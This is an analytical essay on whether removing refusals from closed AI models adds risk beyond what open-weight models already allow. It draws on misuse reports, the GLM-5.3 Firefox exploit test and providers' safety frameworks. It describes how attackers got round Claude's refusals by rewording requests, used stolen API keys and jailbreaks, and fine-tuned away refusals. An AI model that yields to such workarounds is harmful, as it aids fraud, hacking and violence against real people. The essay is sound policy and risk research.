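For example, an attack that would kill a million people might be attempted once a year on average. If a closed model with its refusals removed adds 0.001 to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and open-weight models catch up after four months, the chance that it causes an extra successful attack is about 1 in 3,000. The expected toll is about 333 deaths. By comparison, eight extra frauds of $50,000 each would cost $400,000.

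Once an open-weight model provides the same help, the average rises to 1,000 deaths a year for as long as the danger lasts. A four-month delay is still valuable, but defences that permanently reduce the danger are worth much more.

High stakes also make it harder to dismiss a small advantage. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a closed model adds nothing in biology, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it adds 0.01. The best guess is zero, but the average is 0.001, the figure in the example above. The best guess may be good enough for petty fraud, but the analyst needs much stronger evidence that the closed model adds nothing when the possible harm is a pandemic. A record without incidents provides little evidence, because a real risk of 1 in 3,000 would usually produce none.

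The physical difficulty of biological attacks is somewhat reassuring. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Language models mainly help with information, so they may do little for the stages that require materials and practical skill. For example, if the chance of getting through planning is 0.2 and the chance of completing everything else is 0.01, the overall chance is 0.002. Raising the chance for planning to 0.8 increases the overall chance to only 0.008.

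That is still an increase of 0.006, six times the figure in the earlier example. Anterola and colleagues also warn that simple multiplication can understate the risk, because attackers may have several ways to complete a stage and need only one to work.

Any such total depends heavily on guesses about very unlikely events, so Commey leaves the cost of catastrophes as an input for the user to choose. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

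### The missing measurements

The evidence for *c* is limited, though better than for most of the other inputs. Anterola and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. If *a* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.2, the added success could therefore be from zero to about 0.15. The rate also depends on how much computing the attacker pays for.

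To calculate the difference, researchers also need to measure *a* on the same tasks and for the same kinds of people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

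The detection rate is even harder for outsiders to estimate. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to know, including how often identity checks approve the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring, and how often they take over legitimate accounts. Some of these figures may not be public, so the researchers used their own guesses. Even a perfect measurement of *d* wouldn't show whether people give up or switch to an open-weight model after a provider stops them, and the two versions of the formula give quite different answers.

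Nobody has a reliable count of attempts either. Anterola and colleagues therefore start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, a provider would have to limit attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. They present these figures as illustrations and do not include the benefits of AI for defenders.

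The $68 billion also doesn't measure the marginal risk of removing refusals, because its baseline is crime without AI rather than crime that uses open-weight models. Refusals do little to prevent phishing and other email fraud, which together with common malware make up about 73% of the total.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for expected harm because they judged the evidence too weak. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to work with weak evidence. Experts estimate each input as a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The spread shows how uncertain the total is, but its accuracy still depends on the experts' estimates.

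## Which models do attackers use, and what followed the release of strong open weights?

Whether attackers choose the model that gives them the best chance of success is partly a question of fact. Many attackers use closed models, whose providers can watch them and ban them, sometimes for work that an open-weight model could probably do. They would have little reason to use closed models if open-weight models were perfect substitutes.

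### Misuse of closed models

Anthropic (2025) described criminals using Claude to run romance scams and a shop for stolen payment cards. In another case that year, criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

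Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, data theft, propaganda and surveillance. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation, where somebody trained another model on Claude's answers.

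Several of these people made an effort to get or keep access to Claude. Some used stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense.

| Who used Claude | What they did | How they got access |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Stole companies' data and demanded payment | Partly with a victim's API key, for about three weeks |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Targeted 42 organisations, mostly in European politics and media, and got into at least 14 | Stolen API keys, for a month |
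| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Partly with victims' API keys |
| A fake-news producer in Bangladesh | Wrote at least 1,500 false headlines | 29 accounts, used in rotation |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propagandists | Planned influence campaigns | VPNs and foreign phone numbers, because Claude is blocked in Iran |

The last two rows are good evidence that open-weight models are not perfect substitutes. The producer in Bangladesh kept switching between Claude accounts, even though writing fake headlines doesn't require a frontier model and nobody bans the user of a downloaded one. Perhaps Claude wrote better Bengali or was just the tool this person knew.

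A Kenyan case suggests that some people move from one closed model to another. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform after being removed. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans.

The extortionist in the table also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, and all of them failed. At least one criminal therefore thought the newest closed model was worth a lot of effort, even though open-weight models were free.

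Another group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but it sent requests to a different model and stole customers' login details. The fraud depended on customers wanting Claude in particular and not noticing, at least for a while, that they were using something else.

### What refusals stopped

Anthropic's reports on hacking and influence operations include no case of someone using hosted fine-tuning to remove Claude's refusals. This is weak evidence that attackers don't use fine-tuning this way, because only enterprise customers can fine-tune Claude. Providers that have offered fine-tuning more widely would be more likely to see a case.

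Attackers may also have had little need for it, since Claude helped them with most of what they wanted while its refusals were in place. Many of the tasks looked like ordinary programming, translation or editing. When Claude did refuse, some people found a way around it:

- In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.
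- The builders of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia met refusals at several points, including over a document that Claude had identified as political defamation. They negotiated milder wording and carried on.
- Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas from somebody who was tracking Uyghurs in Syria for what appeared to be Chinese state security.

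These refused requests give some idea of what removing Claude's refusals would have added. They were a small part of each operation, but complying with the first could have got people arrested or killed. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would probably have complied with all of them, though Anthropic can't tell whether anyone then used one.

Attackers can also get past refusals without changing a model's weights by using a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that makes a model comply when it would normally refuse. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider of a closed one can fix a known jailbreak for every user.

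### Why providers' reports can't show the whole picture

A provider sees only the misuse of its own models. If 100 attackers use Claude and Anthropic catches half of them, it will report 50 cases whether ten or ten thousand other attackers are running open-weight models privately. Such reports can show that some attackers prefer closed models, but not what share of attackers do.

*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, discusses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to write malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The firm warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so these figures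 probably understate what the most skilled attackers are doing.

For most of the period that Anthropic's latest report covers, attackers had no open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, or GLM-5.3, which came out in August. An attacker who chose Claude in February might choose an open-weight model today.

There is much less evidence about attacks that use open-weight models. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The French-speaking hacktivist and the Russian-speaking extortionist both used publicly available attack software while relying on Claude.

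Some attackers use several models. One part of the hacktivist's system checked findings from different AI models. The producer in Bangladesh used Claude to write 1,500 image descriptions, which another company's model probably turned into pictures. Anthropic doesn't identify the other models in either case, so they could have been closed, open-weight or a mix.

Criminals are interested in open-weight models. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that soon after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). But he added that much of the AI-written malware in real attacks wasn't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI to expand their operations as much as they would like.

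### What attackers gain and lose

An attacker deciding between these models has roughly five options.

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, own account | Strongest models on sale, nothing to set up | Refusals, monitoring and bans |
| Closed model, stolen API key | Same models, with the cost and suspicion falling on the key's owner | Refusals, and access ends when somebody notices |
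| Closed model, fine-tuned to remove refusals | Fewer refusals | Mostly older or smaller models, and the provider can check the customer, the training data and the result |
| Open-weight model, rented | Cheap, no hardware needed | The hosting company may keep records or close the account |
| Open-weight model, own hardware | No provider to monitor or ban the user | Costly equipment, technical work, and less capability than the best closed models |

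Stolen keys make closed models more attractive to attackers, because a ban is a much less serious threat to someone with a supply of other people's keys than to someone with one account in their own name. Anthropic describes an established criminal trade in which brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who replace each key as it runs out.

Open-weight models could undercut the trade in stolen keys, jailbreaks and custom malicious models. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy these could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools. Travis Lanham of Armadin, another security company, pointed out that neither providers nor defenders can see someone who runs the model locally.

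Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, says this privacy matters more than the extra ability of the best closed models. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so attackers would gain more from an agent they can run privately on many tasks than from one that is exceptionally good at a few. If this is right, a closed model's lead on the hardest tasks adds little to most crime, though it could still greatly help the few attackers who need those tasks done.

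Removing refusals through hosted fine-tuning currently looks like a poor choice for most attackers. It leaves more evidence with the provider than ordinary use does, and it usually produces a weaker model than one they could download.

### The release of GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 is close to a natural experiment, because researchers can compare what happened before and after it. Before August 2026, only organisations that Anthropic trusted could use Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 then gave everyone similar hacking ability. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

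Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to delay the release of its weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that these included screening risky requests, monitoring what the model did and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights.

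Z.ai's release of the weights is only a partial experiment, because there is no comparison case in which it kept them private. Closed models were also improving during the same months, and defenders were using both open and closed models to find and fix flaws.

### Epoch AI's Firefox test

The best evidence of what GLM-5.3 made possible comes from a controlled test at Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model the resources of an unsophisticated hacker and asked it to attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out, including security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

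GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but that covers only repeating the attack once the setup works. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A real attacker might spend less on preparation or more on failed attempts.

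GLM-5.3 couldn't break into Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 more trying. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. The Firefox attacks may be harder to repeat now, because those on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

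Anthropic had earlier tested Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox security fixes, and the model built 8 working attacks. This result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and a more powerful kind of attack, while Epoch AI counted browser versions. But the two results show that an open-weight model could do a version of this work within months of the closed one. Anthropic also found that its public models could build some attacks with their safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

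In Epoch AI's test, neither GLM-5.3 nor any company hosting it refused or blocked the researchers' requests. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Somebody who wanted to attack Firefox in October therefore didn't need to remove the refusals from a closed model. A closed model might still have helped somebody who wanted to attack Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed.

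### The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities

In late October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions a flaw known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Lambert describes the growth in disclosed vulnerabilities as exponential and cites a newspaper report that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain.

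Disclosures rose less than two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, but the rise may reflect defenders' work, because a disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it. Much of that work was done with closed models, including the Claude models Anthropic used for its thousands of reports to open-source projects. Z.ai's models also contributed, as the company announced in August that they had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have been a cause, because Moonshot didn't release its weights until November.

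Attacks that exploit software flaws were also becoming more common before GLM-5.3 existed. Mishcon de Reya cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which such attacks accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Digital Today reports that attackers were already exploiting some flaws within a day of disclosure. They used one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten hours.

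A large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October is also hard to attribute to open-weight models. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have suffered major thefts for years, so these thefts are weak evidence of whether new software flaws are causing new kinds of harm.

GLM-5.3 has therefore most clearly affected what an attacker could do for a given sum, which Epoch AI measured directly. The evidence doesn't show how many attackers have used the model. Some may have done so undetected, because there is usually no way to tell from stolen data which model the thief used.

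### Would an openly released Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, drew a bolder conclusion from the same events. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, cybersecurity incidents would have increased, but because an existing trend sped up rather than because of a sudden jump.

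Lambert was answering warnings made when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers would be able to exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software. Lambert considered this last warning more reasonable than the others.

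HumanXAI (2026) recounts a prediction by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, that open-weight models would catch up with closed models at finding software flaws in about six months. Every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit these flaws without leaving traces for the police. The first part of the prediction was about right. There is no public evidence for the second, though such evidence would be hard to find if gangs left no traces.

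The defenders' head start weakens Lambert's argument. Before GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent about five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If Anthropic had released the weights in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. To conclude that an April release would have been fine, we would have to assume that those five months made little difference. The slow pace of fixes gives this assumption some support, but the flaws that were fixed may have been the most dangerous.

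A month is also a short time to judge by, because criminals have to learn about a new model, work out how to use it and build it into their operations. Baker thought that most of them lacked the necessary skill. If lack of skill is the main obstacle, harm could grow slowly for a year as tools get easier to use.

Lambert returned to the argument on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, and largely stood by it, but admitted being nervous about it and not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and gave more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability. But Lambert still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. The Firefox attack, for example, is only one step towards harm, because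 a criminal would also have to get people to visit the web page.

Lambert also thinks that open models provide some balance. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that they do so by giving defenders abilities that only a few well-resourced organisations would otherwise have. Those abilities help less when finding flaws is much quicker than fixing them, as it has been this year.

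If Lambert is right about an openly released Mythos, a closed model with its refusals removed should worry us less, at least in hacking, because the provider's external safeguards still apply. The argument doesn't apply to biology, where GLM-5.3's release didn't test the risk and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

### Predictions about the first major attack

Lambert complained that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and would probably be wrong. But words such as "severe" and "disaster" are vague enough that both sides could claim to have been right.

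In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major terrorist attack using AI has already happened and ask which mistakes made it possible. They look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments at every stage of a model's life. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may happen, and with two hypothetical scenarios.

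The predictions are about terrorism, so a rise in ransomware or fraud wouldn't test them. A terrorist attack could, if investigators learned which model the attackers used and how they got access to it. For the dispute over closed models, investigators would also need to establish whether the attackers had removed the model's refusals, and whether an open-weight model available at the time would have worked just as well.

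## Is the existence of open-weight models a fair baseline?

Using open-weight models as the baseline takes their supply as given. But developers choose whether to release those models, and they can justify a release by pointing to what closed models already make possible. If open-weight and closed developers each use the other's models as the baseline, both can conclude that their own models add almost no risk.

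### The comparison runs both ways

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can train the refusals out of closed models that customers can fine-tune, as well as open-weight ones, since researchers have done so with both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The usual argument for restricting open-weight models is that anyone can remove their refusals this way, but Gomes thinks restricting downloads would not fix the more fundamental weakness.

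In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the same experiment. They found that removing refusals from a closed model was as easy and cheap as removing them from an open one, and concluded that closed models that offer fine-tuning are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". They advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, and to take this similarity into account when considering export controls on open models.

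Their comparison covers how easily someone can remove refusals, which is only part of the risk. A provider can still monitor how a customer uses a model whose refusals have been removed, or shut the model down. The comparison also dates from when OpenAI offered fine-tuning much more widely than it does now. Gomes wrote in April 2026 that most commercial models could be fine-tuned, a month before OpenAI began turning away new fine-tuning customers.

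People who think that removing refusals from a closed model adds little risk make the same argument in reverse, by pointing to the open-weight models that anyone can download. Both arguments can be correct even if there is a large risk that neither accounts for.

Suppose an attacker succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time with older tools, and 15% of the time with either an open-weight model or a closed model without its refusals. Having both models is no better than having one. If the closed model's provider stops offering fine-tuning, the attacker downloads the open-weight model and still succeeds 15% of the time. If the open-weight model had never come out, the attacker would use the closed one and succeed just as often. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the two together have tripled the attacker's chances compared with older tools.

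One way to divide the ten extra points between the two developers is to average over both orders in which the models might have appeared. Whichever model comes first adds ten points and the other adds none, so each adds five on average. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share responsibility, but it doesn't help the provider decide whether to end fine-tuning now, because ending it would still change nothing.

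Open-weight models are a more reliable baseline for a closed provider than closed models are for an open-weight developer, because downloaded weights remain available after a closed model is withdrawn. If a developer had released weights in 2024 on the grounds that customers could already remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, that justification would have ended when OpenAI shut the model off, but the weights would still be in circulation.

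### How small steps add up

The total can also rise gradually. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success with the best tool already available. An open-weight developer releases a model that raises the chance from 5% to 7%. A closed provider then offers fine-tuning on a model that raises it to 9% once someone removes its refusals, and the two keep taking turns.

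| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (open-weight) | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 (closed, stripped) | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 (open-weight) | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10 (closed, stripped) | 25% | 2 points | 20 points |

If attackers make 100 attempts a year, they succeed 25 times instead of 5, even though every release passed the test. A developer could also easily get around the rule. If its model would add ten points, it could release four weaker versions first. A limit of five points in total would have stopped the third release.

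Moonshot limited the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but how much the release added depends on the comparison. The model scored lower than one that people could already download, so by that comparison it added nothing. But it still scored more than twice as high as Moonshot's previous model. The comparison also matters for open-weight models as a group, which became better at hacking between July and December but stayed about as far behind closed ones.

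The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable. Z.ai and Concordia AI want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. Such a review will be of little use unless someone has decided how large a total increase is too much.

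### What the comparison gets right

It still makes sense to compare a decision with its alternatives, because a provider can prevent only the harm that its decision would cause. GPT-4.1 is worse at hacking than models anyone can download, so withholding it wouldn't stop a well-informed attacker, but it would inconvenience the firms that use fine-tuned copies to draft contracts.

Ignoring alternatives would also lead us to forbid harmless things. A chemistry textbook helps a poisoner, and a street map helps a burglar, compared with having no information. Nobody proposes banning them, partly because the same information is easy to find elsewhere. If a test counted all the help a model gives, including help available from a search engine, nearly every useful model would fail.

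A restriction can even increase risk if people switch to tools that nobody monitors. Gomes expects this to happen if governments restrict open-weight models without providing a supervised alternative. The evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many would-be attackers give up.

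Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole companies. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a convenient argument for a company that sells AI models, but it could still be correct.

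These arguments are strongest for a single decision that leaves the alternatives unchanged, and weaker as a defence of a standing policy. In the example with ten releases, suppose the closed provider had never offered fine-tuning and open-weight developers had still followed the two-point rule. Their five releases would have raised the attacker's chance to 15% instead of 25%. The provider's policy would account for the ten-point difference, although analysing any one release would have shown at most two points.

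If open-weight developers would have released the same models anyway, the policy accounts for only the last two points. So the provider needs to know whether open-weight developers adjust their releases to what is already available, as Moonshot evidently did at least once. The provider should still compare its policy with the alternatives, but the comparison has to include how the policy affects what other developers do.

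### Choosing a baseline

The measured risk of the tenth release depends heavily on the baseline. Here is the same stripped closed model, with its 25% chance of success, compared with three of them:

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Added by the stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool available today | 23% | 2 points |
| Tools available in 2021 | 5% | 20 points |
| Today's models, if every developer kept effective safeguards | 8% | 17 points |

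The best tool available today is the right baseline for a provider deciding whether to offer fine-tuning this month, provided that the decision won't affect what other developers release. But this baseline changes with every release, so comparing against it doesn't show how much has changed over many releases.

Comparing models with a baseline from a fixed date reveals that change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing the most severe risks, does this for biology. To decide whether a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI compares the help the model gives novices with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Capable open-weight models released since then can't make a new model look less dangerous on this test. Anthropic uses 2023 in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company asks whether a model would let a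 well-resourced team do work that would require a world-leading specialist if the team had only the best AI models of that year.

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking has no baseline date. A model reaches the threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. If an open-weight model has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether a new model that removes the same one still reaches the threshold. OpenAI could settle this by naming a baseline year, as it does for biology.

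A baseline fixed at a past date becomes less relevant to decisions over time. By 2030, almost any model may be far better than the tools of 2021, even if it adds nothing to what people can already do by then. Testing also gets harder, because the comparison group would have to work without tools that everyone else uses every day.

The last baseline in the table is what developers could achieve together. It is higher than the 2021 figure because models with safeguards still help with tasks that look harmless. The 8% would have to be an estimate because nobody can observe this outcome, and no provider can bring the outcome about alone. This baseline is the most useful one for a government considering a rule that would bind every developer, but it is little help in deciding what one company should do while the others ignore the rule.

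### When other developers' models change a company's duties

The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to respond to what its competitors do. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High capability, or the more dangerous Critical level, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

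- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

A capable open-weight model could trigger the clause, because its users can run it without any external safeguards. The last condition would be easy to meet, since almost any working filter is more protective than none. Most of the protection would come from the judgement about overall risk, which is a comparison with a baseline that changes over time. OpenAI could make several adjustments over time, each too small to count as meaningful.

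OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes how well other developers protect models that have crossed the thresholds. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to this step, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a decision without any public acknowledgement.

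Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The wording may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity.

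OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for biology and has no clause that relaxes safeguards because of other developers. It does cite a rule about "similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as a reason not to update a model's safety report. That is a much smaller concession than weakening the model's safeguards.

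Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the current version, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so after finding that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, it has to explain several things in its Risk Report, a safety assessment that it publishes every three to six months:

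- how its models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or developing better ones
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. That acknowledgment would reveal the problem in the earlier example, where two models each added nothing but together tripled an attacker's chances.

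Competitors' behaviour can also make Anthropic's duties stricter. Anthropic has made commitments about models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can. It also promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of all competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

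Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happened, Anthropic's competitors would be less careful, which would make its marginal risk look smaller.

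Z.ai and Concordia AI use closed models as a baseline for open-weight ones. Under their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a release that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A release that matches the frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, while one well below it needs only lighter measures. Z.ai has a stake in this scale because its own models have generally trailed the best closed ones.

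The duties attached to a model under this scale can shrink without the model becoming any safer. An open-weight model that matched the closed frontier in April might be well below it by December but could still do just as much damage. The framework partly guards against this with "red lines", unacceptable outcomes that should halt a release. Z.ai and Concordia AI also recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't control the weights after release.

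### Open-weight models trained on closed models' answers

Closed developers also affect the baseline directly through distillation, in which another developer sends many requests to a strong closed model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. If that developer then publishes the weights, the closed model has helped create the open-weight model it is compared with.

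In an August 2026 report on potential catastrophic risks, Anthropic warned that a distilled model might inherit dangerous capabilities but lack adequate safeguards, according to 龙's article *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The original model could then contribute to harm even if its own safeguards worked perfectly.

Suppose, for example, that the best open-weight model gives an attacker a 23% chance of success, and that six of those percentage points come from training on one provider's answers. The provider's own model gives a 25% chance without its refusals. Removing the refusals then adds two points compared with the open-weight model that exists, but eight compared with the one that would have existed without that training.

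The smaller figure is still the right one for deciding whether to offer fine-tuning today, because refusing wouldn't remove what the open-weight model has already learned. The other six points belong in an assessment of the provider's earlier decisions about whom to sell access to and how closely to watch for bulk copying, since otherwise they wouldn't be counted anywhere.

Removing refusals from a closed model could also make distillation more dangerous. The model may answer requests that it would otherwise have declined, and someone could train an open-weight model on those answers. That open-weight model would remain available after the provider had closed the person's account, so the added risk could last much longer than the modified closed model.

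Providers can only partly prevent others from distilling their models. 龙, citing an article in The Information, reports that a former Anthropic researcher said preventing distillation completely was basically impossible. A provider could reserve its best models for its own products, but it would lose income and its customers would lose access. Weakening a model in dangerous subjects before selling it, as Anthropic did with Fable's cybersecurity skills, would probably leave less for others to copy. Supporters of open-source software argue that distilled models also help defenders, and cite the break-in at Hugging Face, where investigators relied on an open-weight model.

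It is unclear how much of open-weight models' ability comes from distillation and how much from their developers' own research. This matters because Anthropic's policy allows it to compare its models' risks with those that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If much of an open-weight model's ability comes from training on Claude's answers, and Anthropic could have prevented some of that distillation, then part of the model's risk was avoidable.

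## What does easy removal of refusals mean for safety cases?

Comparing a model with its rivals can show how much harm it adds, but a provider usually wants to claim that its model is safe enough to sell. Engineers make such claims in safety cases, which six UK industries already use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how AI developers could write them too.

### The parts of a safety case

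A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the chance of a model causing a catastrophe in the next year is below 0.1%. It then breaks this claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results. The case also depends on assumptions about how people will use the system. Two relevant examples from Clymer and colleagues are that nobody outside the company can access the weights and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.

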